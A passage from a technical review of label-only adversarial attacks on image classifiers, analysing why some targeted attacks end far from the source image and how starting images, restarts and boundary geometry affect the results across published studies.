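Wei and colleagues also showed that changing how they trained the network shifted the pattern. After one pass through the training data, the easiest target was 8. After ten passes, the easiest were 2, 3 and 8, and after 30 passes they were 2, 4 and 5. Halving or doubling the number of features in the network's layers also changed the ranking. Digit 1 stayed among the easiest to leave in all of these tests.

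Vo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 counts come from one trained network, so a class pair that stands out in them might look ordinary on a second network with the same design.

One extreme class pair stayed hard under a different attack. Wei and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel by a small fixed amount. Even when they repeated it over several steps, it turned none of 1,135 images of a 1 into a 0. This method can also darken pixels, so a rule that allows only brightening can't be the reason. For this network, turning a 1 into a 0 seems to have been hard in itself, at least for attacks that follow gradients.

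### Are similar classes easier to reach?

Two CIFAR-10 studies support the idea that a picture of a dog passes for a cat more easily than for a ship. Both used one-pixel attacks, which change a single pixel by any amount. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) lists dog and cat as a vulnerable pair, and reports similar numbers of successes in both directions for most pairs of classes. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) describes a network on which images of class 5 were easy to turn into class 3 but hardly ever became class 8 (dog, cat and ship in the dataset's usual numbering).

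The 2021 study also ran the attack on the foreground and the background separately. Most of the vulnerable class pairs remained more vulnerable than others when the attack changed only the foreground, but they were not noticeably more vulnerable when it changed only the background. The effect of the class pair therefore seems to depend mainly on the pixels that show the object. The study suggests that the cause is the shape of the decision boundary and its angle to the direction of the change.

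These results provide little evidence about hard cases, however. A one-pixel attack succeeds on images that already lie very close to a boundary, while a hard case is one where the decision-based attack ends far from the source image. A class pair could easily have many images of both kinds.

Similarity predicts difficulty less well for digits. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may play a role, because 5 looks like 6 and 7 looks like 9, and the attack did well on 6 to 5 and 9 to 7. But the attack turned only 38% of 6s into 5s, compared with 82% into 2s. Similarity also can't explain why 9 to 7 succeeded much more often than 7 to 9, unless the measure gives different values in the two directions.

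The white stork in Vo and colleagues' ImageNet example doesn't fit either. It was a hard case with the goldfish but not with the digital watch, even though the goldfish, like the stork, is an animal. However, the target class and the starting image changed together, so a different goldfish image might have worked as well as the watch.

### Choosing the target by the classifier's scores

The classifier's scores measure more exactly how close an image is to a class. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) used these scores to choose easy and hard targets for 100 images. They attacked DenseNet-121, a standard ImageNet classifier.

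| Target label | Average probability before the attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Preset in a 2017 competition | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Least likely | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

The attack needed more queries for less likely targets, but the effect was small. It needed only about twice as many queries for the least likely label as for the second most likely one, even though the least likely label began with a probability more than four million times lower. The median was one query for all three kinds of target.

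The means probably leave out the failures, because Cai and colleagues allowed up to 50 queries and the highest count in the table is 15. If the three failures each counted as 50 queries, the mean for the least likely label would rise from 2.2 to about 3.6.

These numbers are not comparable with the 50,000 queries that Vo and colleagues allowed, because Cai and colleagues' attacker has far more information. It can see the scores of the network under attack and has full access to 20 other networks. Before sending its first query, it uses those 20 to calculate a change that should fool them all, and this change often fools the network under attack too. A median of one query therefore mainly reflects how well an attack on the other networks transfers.

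The two attacks also have different success criteria. Cai and colleagues' attack has no starting image and stops as soon as it gets the target label with each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255, without trying to make the change smaller. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, that limit allows an $l_2$ distortion of up to 24.3, well above the 15 at which Vo and colleagues call a case hard.

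Their way of choosing targets would still be useful for studying hard cases, because it works on individual images. A researcher with a copy of the CIFAR-10 network could record the score it gives the target class on each source image before the attack. If that score predicted the final distortion better than the pair of classes did, much of the apparent class-pair effect would come from individual images whose classification was already ambiguous.

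### Separating the classes from the pictures

In the exhaustive CIFAR-10 test, the car-to-dog and car-to-bird cells contain the same 1,000 cars but differ in target class, starting images and random seeds. The car-to-dog and truck-to-dog cells share a target class but differ in source class, source images, random seeds and possibly starting images. If the car-to-dog cell has many hard cases, the cause could be the combination of classes or a poor set of dog starting images.

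The size of this risk depends on how the attacker drew starting images from the pool, which Vo and colleagues leave unclear. They write that each target class "has its own starting image". If the attacker used the same dog picture for every source image, one awkward picture could produce hard cases for all nine source classes. If the attacker chose a new dog picture from the pool for each source image, the effect would be weaker, though a poor pool would still make every choice worse. Their example of one car and two dogs showed that results can differ a lot even when both classes stay the same.

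A crossed design, in which every source image meets every starting image, would separate these effects. For example, a researcher could draw ten source images and ten starting images from each CIFAR-10 class and run every combination with three random seeds. That makes

$$90 \times 10 \times 10 \times 3 = 27{,}000$$

runs, because there are 90 ordered class pairs. At 50,000 queries per run, this takes at most 1.35 billion queries per attack, less than a third of the exhaustive test's limit.

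Write $d_{ijr}$ for the final distortion with source image $i$ from class $s$, starting image $j$ from class $t$ and random seed $r$. A suitable model is

$$\log d_{ijr} = \mu + S_s + T_t + P_{st} + I_{it} + J_{js} + M_{ij} + e_{ijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $S_s$ and $T_t$ are the separate effects of the source and target classes, and $P_{st}$ is the effect of their combination. $I_{it}$ measures how much harder or easier one source image is than others of its class when the target is $t$. $J_{js}$ does the same for a starting image when the source class is $s$. $M_{ij}$ is the effect of pairing source image $i$ with starting image $j$, and $e_{ijr}$ is the variation between random seeds. Using the distortion itself, rather than only whether it exceeds 0.9, keeps the information from runs that end below the threshold.

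For car to dog, the results could look like this:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One dog picture leads to high distortion with every car | the starting image |
| One car ends with high distortion from every dog picture | the source image |
| The same car and dog end well with one seed and badly with another | the random seed |
| Cars end badly with every target class | the source class |
| Dogs are a poor target for every source class | the target class |
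| Most cars end badly from most dogs, but cars do well with other targets and dogs with other sources | the class pair |

The 300 runs for each class pair would still involve only ten source images and ten starting images, so adding images would make the estimate of $P_{st}$ much more precise, but adding seeds would help little. Since Wei and colleagues' rankings changed with training, the researcher should also repeat the runs on at least one newly trained network. If a class pair is hard on only one of the networks, the difficulty would reflect where that network's boundary happened to fall, even if the pair was hard for every car and dog image in the sample.

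## How much depends on the starting image, and does trying several help?

A different starting image can turn a hard case into a non-hard one, even with the same source image and target class. An attacker who tries several starting images usually finds an adversarial image closer to the source, but each additional start helps less, and running the whole attack from every start takes many queries. Some methods use fewer by testing most candidates with only a query or two and running the full attack from just one.

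### Ten starting images for each source image

Vo and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test the effect of the starting image. They drew 100 random pairs from set A, on which the Boundary Attack had failed, and 100 from set B, on which Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had failed. For each pair, they kept the source image and the target class but replaced the starting image with ten others, chosen at random from test images that the network labelled correctly. They gave each attack 50,000 queries per starting image. They repeated the experiment with 100 pairs from the non-hard set C and with pairs from a class-balanced set.

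The results are bubble charts without numbers. Each bubble is one source image, its height is the average distortion over the ten starts, and its size is the standard deviation. On both hard subsets and the balanced subset, the older attacks mostly had higher averages and larger standard deviations than RamBoAttack. On the non-hard subset, all the attacks did about equally well.

The balanced subset is the fairest evidence because Vo and colleagues didn't choose its pairs based on how an attack had done on them. A pair is in a hard subset because an attack failed from one particular starting image. Ten new images should do better on average than one that had already failed, so the hard subsets can't show how common bad starting images are. They could show how often a new image succeeds where the first one failed, but the paper doesn't report how many runs still ended at 0.9 or above.

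A bubble does limit what the best of its ten starts can have achieved. If ten distortions have average $m$ and standard deviation $s$ (dividing by ten), the smallest of them must satisfy

$$m - 3s \;\leq\; d_{\min} \;\leq\; m - \frac{s}{3}.$$

If a pair of source image and target class averaged 1.1 over the ten starts, with a standard deviation of 0.9, at least one start ended at 0.8 or lower, so an attacker who tried all ten images would have got below the threshold for a hard case. A pair that averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 was hard from all ten, because every start ended at 1.1 or higher.

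The standard deviation also includes variation from the random seeds, and Vo and colleagues don't mention repeating a run from the same starting image. Ten runs from one dog picture with different random seeds would also have produced a bubble. Only the difference in size between the two bubbles would be due to the starting images.

The best starting image depends on the attack, as it did with the two dog pictures and the car. Each dog picture's distance from the car is the same for every attack, so distance alone can't predict which picture will work better. An attacker who switches to another attack may have to look for a good starting image again.

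Running the full attack from each of the ten images would take 500,000 queries. Vo and colleagues argue that this trial and error also makes an attacker easier to detect, because the service receives many more queries.

### Four hundred starts on one digit

In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) measured the spread for a single image more finely by attacking one handwritten digit from MNIST about 400 times, each time from a different random starting point. The attacks were untargeted, so they used no image of a target class.

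Sign-OPT's final distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which uses the network's gradients, mostly ended between 1.41 and 1.47. Sign-OPT's range was about three times as wide, although its best run had lower distortion than C&W usually reached. Xiao and colleagues say the range is wider because a decision-based attack moves only along the boundary, whereas C&W can also cross the regions on either side.

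On a neural network, Sign-OPT's final distortion was at most 14% higher from an unlucky start than from the luckiest one. The difference was much larger on a classifier made of many small decision trees, where final distortions ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5. Both results come from a single image, so they don't show how much the final distortion usually varies with the start. The 14% difference is also too small to explain hard cases, which end at three or more times the usual distortion. Targeted attacks may depend more on the start than this untargeted test suggests.

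### The price of restarting

The simplest remedy is to run the whole attack from several starts and keep the best result. Xiao and colleagues compared this with their own method, BOSH, on MNIST, using Sign-OPT as the underlying attack in every row of the table. A trial succeeded if its final distortion was below 1.0.

| Method | Starts | Mean distortion | Success rate | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
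| Plain restarts | 1 | 1.07 | 49% | 25,456 |
| Plain restarts | 30 | 0.98 | 57% | 771,283 |
| Plain restarts | 50 | 0.94 | 63% | 1,268,392 |
| Plain restarts | 100 | 0.91 | 65% | 2,567,382 |
| Halving only | 30 | 0.99 | 55% | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 67% | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 50 | 0.88 | 71% | 409,841 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 71% | 829,865 |

A hundred plain restarts lowered the mean distortion by 15% and used a hundred times as many queries. The first 29 extra starts lowered it by 0.09 with about 746,000 queries, while the last 50 lowered it by only 0.03 with 1.3 million.

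Diminishing returns are expected when picking the best of many random results. If the final distortions followed a bell curve, the best of ten runs would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Ninety more runs would therefore improve the result less than the first ten did.

BOSH reduces the cost by giving up early on searches that are going badly. It keeps a pool of search directions from the source image and works in rounds:

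1. It runs the underlying attack for a fixed number of steps on every direction in the pool.
2. It measures the distance to the boundary in each direction and drops the worst part of the pool, usually half.
3. It fills the empty places with new directions, chosen using everything the search has recorded so far.
4. It makes the next round longer and starts again.

To choose new directions, BOSH divides all recorded directions into the best 20% and the other 80%. It then estimates each group's density over the space of directions, $l(u)$ for the good group and $g(u)$ for the rest. It draws 100 candidates from the good group's distribution and picks one by the ratio $l(u)/g(u)$. In the main text and pseudocode, this is the candidate with the lowest ratio, but the proof in the appendix requires the highest. The highest also makes more sense, because a high ratio means that a direction resembles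 many good ones and few bad ones. Drawing and comparing the candidates takes no queries because it uses only recorded distances.

The "halving only" row shows the effect of halving without adding new directions. With 30 starts, halving used about a fifth of the queries of plain restarts and ended at a distortion of 0.99 instead of 0.98, so an attacker can drop the worst searches early with almost no increase in distortion. Adding new directions lowered the distortion by a further 0.08 for about 91,000 queries. Xiao and colleagues found that the best final direction usually came from these additions rather than from the original 30.

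BOSH used 252,000 queries, enough for about ten plain restarts. Even 30 plain restarts only reached 0.98, so BOSH probably did at least 0.07 better than plain restarts would with the same number of queries. On ImageNet, BOSH lowered Sign-OPT's mean distortion from 1.43 to 1.18.

Halving would be easy to adapt to a targeted attack by using a pool of target-class images instead of random directions. Replacing the dropped searches is harder, because a new direction is useless unless it leads to the target class.

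### Building a start instead of finding one

A targeted attack can also begin from an artificial picture. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, cut small patches out of target-class images and pasted them into the source image. If the source image shows a water bottle, the classifier may label it "lion" once a lion's face is pasted onto the bottle, even though most of the pixels are unchanged.

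To find the patches, they used a second network to mark the parts of each target-class image that mattered most for its label, then smoothed the marked area so that it covered whole features such as a face. They scaled and moved the patches at random to make 50 composite images for each source image. They sent these to the classifier one by one, starting with the closest to the source image, until one got the target label. This usually took no more than ten queries.

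They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, using a version of the Boundary Attack that favours certain kinds of change. A trial succeeded when the $l_2$ distortion fell below 25.89, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Start | Success at 1,000 queries | Success at 15,000 queries | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|
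| Closest target-class image | 9% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches | 38% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, attack retuned | 49% | 96% | 1,028 |

The comparison is demanding because the old method already picked the target-class image closest to the source image, rather than a random one. Pasted patches still cut the median number of queries by 72% and halved the failure rate at 15,000 queries from 20% to 10%. Some of those failures were presumably slow runs that would have succeeded with more queries, rather than hard cases.

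Diehl and colleagues give two reasons why pasted patches should help. The composite starts closer to the source image, and it differs in fewer pixels, so the attack has less to search. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which matters more. The attacker also needs a second network to find the patches, although Diehl and colleagues expect other ways of cutting out an object to work too.

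Some composites were under the distortion limit before the attack began. In one case, a patch showing a snake met the success criterion after a single query. Diehl and colleagues conclude that the criterion is too generous, since a picture that visibly contains both a car and a dog shouldn't count as adversarial when the classifier labels it "dog".

### Choosing among fifty real images

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compare target-class images using few queries. The attacker first finds the boundary between the source image and one target-class image by binary search, which takes about 20 queries on ImageNet. Suppose this boundary is at a distance of 85 from the source image. For each further target-class image, the attacker queries the point at distance 85 in that image's direction. If the point isn't classified as the target class, the attacker drops the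 image after this one query. If it is, the boundary must be closer in this direction, and another binary search finds the shorter distance.

With one image, the first boundary point lay at a distortion of about 85. With 50 images, the best one was more than 30 closer, for about 110 extra queries. A simple calculation shows why the cost is so low. In a random order, the $k$-th image beats all the earlier ones with probability $1/k$, so the expected number of improvements after the first image is

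$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{50} \approx 3.5.$$

The method needs 49 single queries plus three or four binary searches of about 20 queries each. The total is about 120 queries, which is close to the reported figure.

For comparison, when the targeted version of the attack started from a random target-class image, it needed about 1,000 queries to reach a median distortion of 56 on a ResNet-50. Choosing among 50 images therefore saved several hundred queries at the beginning. Reza and colleagues report that their attacks also converged faster afterwards, and they recommend the method for other attacks.

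An attack that starts closer to the source image may converge faster but can still get stuck before reaching a good end point, as the next section explains. The published curves show that choosing the starting image from 50 candidates helps on average, but they don't show how many hard cases it removes.

### A start that needs no queries

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, describes a way to choose the first direction without any queries. The method splits the source image into blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It combines each pattern's strength in the image with what is known about how sensitive classifiers are to that kind of pattern. It uses the result to draw a random mix of patterns, which it converts into pixel changes.

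According to the paper, the boundary is closer along the resulting direction than along a random one, and the direction aligns better with the true gradient. Better alignment is valuable because random directions almost never have it. On a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically only about 0.018 away from zero. A cosine as high as 0.1 would occur roughly once in 70 million random directions, so an attacker can't expect to find one by restarting.

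However, the method is designed for untargeted attacks. The statistics of the source image may indicate which changes a classifier is sensitive to, but they contain no information about whether the new label will be "dog" or "ship". The method therefore can't replace an image of the target class in a targeted attack.

### How GuidedRay uses target-class images

*GuidedRay*, published in September 2026, gives the clearest figures on the number of starting images in a targeted attack. It measures distortion as the largest change to any single pixel value (the maximum-change norm). Changing every value by a given amount produces the same distortion as changing only one value by that amount, so GuidedRay considers only directions that move every value up or down by the same amount.

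A direction is thus a list of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel value. To get one from a starting image $\tilde{x}$, the attack checks whether each value is higher or lower than in the source image $x$:

$$\theta = \text{sign}(\tilde{x} - x).$$

This step loses information. The straight line from the source image to a dog picture always ends in the class "dog", but the line in direction $\theta$ doesn't pass through the dog picture and may never reach that class. In a test of 200 distances along each direction, directions made from target-class images reached the target class in 38.7% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet, compared with 21.5% and 0.5% for directions made from images of other classes.

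The attack must therefore find a working direction before it can begin to reduce the distortion. It picks one of the starting images at random and changes it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. It turns the result into a direction and tests this with a single query, at the point

$$x + r\,\theta, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is now the altered image and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The point is exactly as far from the source image in the $l_2$ norm as the altered image is.

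Suppose a toy picture has three values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and an altered starting image has the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. The differences are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, so the signs are plus, minus, minus. The distance $r$ is $\sqrt{0.26/3} \approx 0.29$, and the test point is about 0.49, 0.21 and 0.61. If the classifier gives this point the target label, the attack keeps the direction and finds the boundary along it by binary search. It then flips the signs in blocks of pixels, from large to small, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. If the test fails, the attack drops the direction, even though a point at another distance along it might have worked.

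The paper reports that 47.2% of ImageNet directions made from unaltered target-class images pass the one-query test. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that reached the target class at any of 200 distances, because every direction that passes the one-query test reaches the target class. One possible reason is that the 200-distance test clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, while the formula for the one-query test does not include clipping.

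Variety among the directions matters more than their average quality. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with sets of 200 directions, about 38% of directions worked in the least varied sets and 40% in the most varied, but only 73% of the least varied sets contained at least one working direction, compared with 98% of the most varied. If directions worked independently of each other, a set of 200 failures would be practically impossible even at a 38% success rate. Similar directions evidently tend to fail together, so slightly altered copies of a bad starting image are likely to be bad too.

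### More images or more queries?

*GuidedRay* counts every test of a direction against the query budget, so its results show the value of extra images without extra queries. The table gives the success rate in 1,000 trials. A trial succeeded if no pixel value changed by more than 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets or 0.2 on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. (CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.)

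| Dataset | Starting images | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 27.5% | 38.1% | 53.1% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 29.5% | 39.8% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 31.3% | 43.3% | 64.7% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
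| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 5.4% | 13.3% | 34.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.3% | 36.2% | 78.4% | 91.1% |

On ImageNet, extra starting images helped more than extra queries. At 5,000 queries, going from one image to 30 raised the success rate from 40.2% to 77.4%. An attacker with 30 images and 1,000 queries did better than one with a single image and 5,000 queries. Almost half of the gain came from the first two extra images.

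CIFAR-10 shows the opposite pattern. With one starting image, going from 500 to 5,000 queries raised the success rate by 67 percentage points. Trying nine more starting images added 10 points at 5,000 queries and about 1 point at 500, and the 1-point gain could be chance.

The difference comes largely from how often the attack finds a working direction. In a separate test with up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found one from a single image in 90.6% of trials on CIFAR-10 but only 42.0% on ImageNet. More queries could therefore hardly have raised the ImageNet success rate of 40.2%. With ten images, the attack found a working direction in 75.1% of trials, and the success rate rose to 71.4%.

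The extra images helped mainly because many more trials found a direction to start from. On ImageNet, the search for a direction took 6,264 queries on average with one image and 3,289 with ten, counting each failed trial as 10,000 queries. Successful searches averaged about 1,100 queries in both cases.

This limits what the results show about hard cases in the $l_2$ norm. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump always have a first boundary point and fail when they can't reduce the distortion enough. GuidedRay on ImageNet mostly fails because it finds no working direction, a problem that the method itself partly causes.

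The limits on distortion differ too. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 0.2 gives an $l_2$ distortion of up to about 78, five times the threshold of 15 that Vo and colleagues use for a hard case. A trial that counts as a success for GuidedRay could therefore still be a hard case by their definition.

The number of starting images also affects comparisons between attacks. With one image each and 5,000 queries on ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded in 40.2% of trials and HopSkipJump, the best of the older attacks, in 35.5%. That lead of about 5 points is much smaller than the 37 points GuidedRay gained by using 30 images instead of one. The researchers varied the number of images only for GuidedRay, so HopSkipJump might have gained as much from the same 30 images if it had first used Reza and colleagues' method to choose among them.

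## Why do attacks stall in hard cases?

An attack can end far from the source image for two reasons. The search may be stuck in a local minimum, where all the neighbouring points on the decision boundary are further from the source image, although a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. Or the target region, the set of images that the classifier assigns to the target class, may itself be far from the source image, so that no attack could do better.

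| Change | If the search is stuck | If the target region is far away |
|---|---|---|
| New starting image | may end much closer | can't end closer than the nearest image in the target region |
| Larger query budget | little or no gain | little or no gain |
| Attack with full access to the network | may find a closer image | finds no closer image |

A larger query budget can't show which explanation is right, because the distortion levels off in both. In the car-to-dog example from Vo and colleagues, the attack made no progress even when the budget was doubled to 100,000 queries. The search was therefore not merely slow, but either explanation could account for the stall.

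An attack with full access to the model provides a better test. If it finds a closer image with the target label, the label-only search missed it. Failing to find one is inconclusive, because the full-access attack may also have got stuck. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which describes a full-access attack, notes that most attacks do better with random restarts, especially on networks trained to resist attacks.

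### A boundary with two valleys

Vo and colleagues illustrate the first explanation with toy "pictures" that have only two values, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The decision boundary is the curve

$$z_2 = (z_1-2)(z_1-1)^2(z_1+1)^3,$$

with the target class above it and the source class below. The curve has two valleys, with their lowest points near $z_1 = 0.10$ and $z_1 = 1.74$. Between them is a ridge, which reaches $z_2 = 0$ at $z_1 = 1$.

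Suppose the source point is (1, −3), an illustrative choice that differs from the one in the paper. The squared distance from the source point to a point on the boundary is

$$D^2 = (z_1 - 1)^2 + (z_2 + 3)^2.$$

An idealised attack first moves in a straight line from its starting point towards the source until it meets the boundary. It then moves along the boundary for as long as this brings it closer to the source.

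| | Start at (0, 1) | Start at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from start to source | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| First boundary point | (0.54, −1.14) | (1.41, −1.37) |
| Distance there | 1.91 | 1.68 |
| End point | (0.17, −2.02) | (1.66, −2.80) |
| Final distance | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The final distances are $\sqrt{0.83^2 + 0.98^2} \approx 1.28$ and $\sqrt{0.66^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.69$. With a threshold of 1, the first start gives a hard case and the second doesn't, even though the source point and the classifier are the same.

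The starting point alone determines which valley the attack searches. Both starting points are equally far from the source, but they lie on opposite sides of the ridge, and the straight line from each to the source stays on its own side. An attack that accepts only improvements never moves from the worse valley to the better one, because it would have to cross the top of the ridge, which is at a distance of 3 from the source.

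The example exaggerates the problem because a curve has only one route between its valleys. The boundary for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,071 dimensions, so there may be a way around a ridge.

Real networks have several local minima, but a local minimum produces a hard case only if it is much further from the source image than the best one. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one photograph, and the runs ended in two different minima at about the same distance. When Xiao and colleagues tested Sign-OPT on one handwritten digit, its end points also differed by only 14%.

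### A hundred thousand runs from one start

Vo and colleagues ran each older attack 100,000 times on this toy problem. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the point nearest to the source, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. At that rate, an attacker would need about 28 HopSkipJump runs for an even chance of finding it. Vo and colleagues add that all three attacks can reach the nearest point from a different starting point.

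An attack can head towards the wrong minimum even without the noisy gradient estimates that have been blamed for this failure. In the example with the source at (1, −3), the idealised attack always has the exact downhill direction, yet it still ends in the worse minimum when it starts at (0, 1).

Randomness may have helped HopSkipJump. Its first jump is as long as its current distance from the source, and later jumps shrink gradually, to a tenth of that distance by the hundredth step. A jump in a slightly wrong direction could occasionally carry it over the ridge. The Boundary Attack takes much smaller steps, and Sign-OPT changes its direction little by little.

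Chen and colleagues prove that HopSkipJump's basic method converges, but the proof doesn't rule out a bad local minimum. Let $h(x)$ be the target class's score minus the highest other score, so that the boundary is where $h = 0$. Let $r_t$ be the cosine of the angle between two directions at the boundary point $x_t$: the line from the source image to $x_t$, and the gradient of $h$, which points straight into the target region. With a suitable step size, they show that

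$$0 \leq 1 - r_t \leq c\,t^{\,q-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $q$ is between ½ and 1. As the number of steps $t$ grows, $r_t$ approaches 1, and the line from the source image meets the boundary at a right angle.

The nearest point on a smooth boundary has this property, but so does every other local minimum. In the two-valley example, $r = 1$ at both end points and at the top of the ridge. The proof also assumes only two classes and an attacker who knows the exact gradient, so an attacker who sees only labels has an even weaker guarantee.

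### Why targeted attacks are more likely to get stuck

On a flat boundary, one point is closest to the source image and every other point has a closer neighbour, so local minima at different distances can exist only if the boundary bends.

Several untargeted attacks rely on the boundary being nearly flat. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two, qFool and GeoDA, which treat the boundary near the source image as flat because boundaries usually curve little near real images.

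The flat-boundary approximation fails in targeted attacks. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), which introduced qFool, explains that a starting image from the target class can be so far from the source image that the boundary between them can't be treated as flat. The targeted version of qFool therefore estimates a new direction at each step. Reza and colleagues also made separate versions of their attack, one for the low curvature they expect in untargeted attacks and another for the high curvature they expect in targeted ones.

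Strong curvature doesn't always slow an attack down, though. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tracked untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and estimated the curvature at each stage from the second derivatives of the network's loss, a measure of its error. The paper's own attack moved through more strongly curved regions than the attacks it was compared with, yet it reduced distortion faster, especially early on. An attack can more easily descend a strongly curved valley if it is the only one, but when there are two, the attack can get trapped in the wrong one even if both curve gently.

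*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) uses only predicted labels to estimate the boundary's curvature during an attack. Researchers could use such estimates to compare the end points of hard and non-hard cases. However, high curvature at an end point would not show whether a better local minimum exists elsewhere, because curvature describes the boundary only near that point.

### Why gradient estimates become noisy

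According to Vo and colleagues, estimated gradients also become unreliable near a local minimum or on a plateau, a stretch of boundary at a nearly constant distance from the source image. This can stop an attack before it reaches even the nearest local minimum.

HopSkipJump estimates the direction that points straight into the target region. Only the part of this direction that runs along the boundary indicates how to get closer to the source image. That part shrinks to zero at a local minimum, where the direction points directly away from the source, but the random error in the estimate doesn't shrink.

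For example, if the angle between the true direction and the line from the source falls from 45 to 5 degrees, the useful part becomes about eight times smaller. The accuracy of the estimate grows at most with the square root of the number of queries, so the attack would need about 66 times as many queries at each step to keep the same ratio of useful part to noise.

HopSkipJump increases the number of queries per gradient estimate far more slowly. With Chen and colleagues' settings, step $t$ uses $100\sqrt{t}$ queries for its estimate. Excluding binary-search queries, a budget of 50,000 allows about 80 steps, the last of which uses about 900 queries, and a budget of 100,000 allows about 130, the last of which uses about 1,140. Doubling the budget therefore makes the final estimates at most 12% more accurate, so a run stalled by noise can look just like one stuck in a local minimum.

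Sign-OPT has a different problem on a plateau, because it tests each small turn in direction at the old distance from the source image. Suppose the binary search for that distance stopped 0.001 beyond the boundary, while each turn changes the true distance to the boundary by only 0.0001. The test point then has the target label after every turn, including turns that make the distance longer. Sign-OPT therefore counts all 200 of its random turns as improvements, and their sum is another random direction.

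Chen and colleagues also analyse an error that remains in HopSkipJump however many queries it uses. The attack tests points at a small distance $\delta$ from the boundary point, and the boundary may bend over that distance. For a picture with $d$ values, they show that the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2},$$

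where $\lVert\nabla h\rVert$ is the size of the gradient and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. HopSkipJump sets $\delta$ to roughly $D/d$, where $D$ is the current distance from the source image, so the fraction becomes $9L^2D^2 / (8\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2)$.

If $LD/\lVert\nabla h\rVert$ is 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.989, which is nearly perfect. If the gradient is ten times smaller or the distance is ten times larger, the lower limit drops to −0.125, which guarantees nothing useful. The guarantee is therefore weakest when an attack has stalled far from the source image on a part of the boundary where the scores change slowly. The estimate may still be good there, but the attacker can no longer rely on it.

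Vo and colleagues observe that gradient estimation works well early in an attack, when gradients are large, and again close to the source image, where only small refinements remain. They conjecture that hard cases occur where the gradient of the distortion is generally small, which leaves the attack in a local minimum. The gradient of the distortion describes how quickly the distance falls as the attack moves along the boundary, whereas the gradient of $h$ in the formula above describes how quickly the scores change across the boundary.

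The conjecture is plausible, but finding a small gradient where an attack stopped would be weak evidence for it, because the gradient of the distortion is zero at every local minimum, good or bad. To test it, a researcher with the network's weights would have to measure the gradient along the whole path, for both hard and non-hard pairs, and check whether it was already smaller for the hard pairs before the attack stalled.

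### Images far from every boundary

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from BlackboxBench, where Zheng and colleagues looked for images that are difficult for many attacks. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, against a ResNet-50. They counted a decision-based run as a failure if it needed more than 10,000 queries. On some images, every attack either failed or needed many queries.

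They classed the hardest 30% of images as hard, the next 30% as medium and the 30% after that as easy. To see why the levels differed, they plotted two-dimensional slices of image space around selected examples and coloured each point by its predicted class. In these plots, the hard images were far from the class boundaries, while the easy ones were close to a boundary or surrounded by small fragments of other classes.

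A difference between networks fits the same explanation. In the plots, the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 had larger and more continuous class regions than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Most of the attacks also needed more queries, relative to their success rate, against the two newer networks.

However, the plots give only an upper limit on an image's distance from the boundary. A slice shows only two of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, and the nearest boundary point almost certainly lies outside it. An image that looks far from the boundary in the slice may therefore be close to it in another direction. Zheng and colleagues also compared the plots by eye and did not report the distances.

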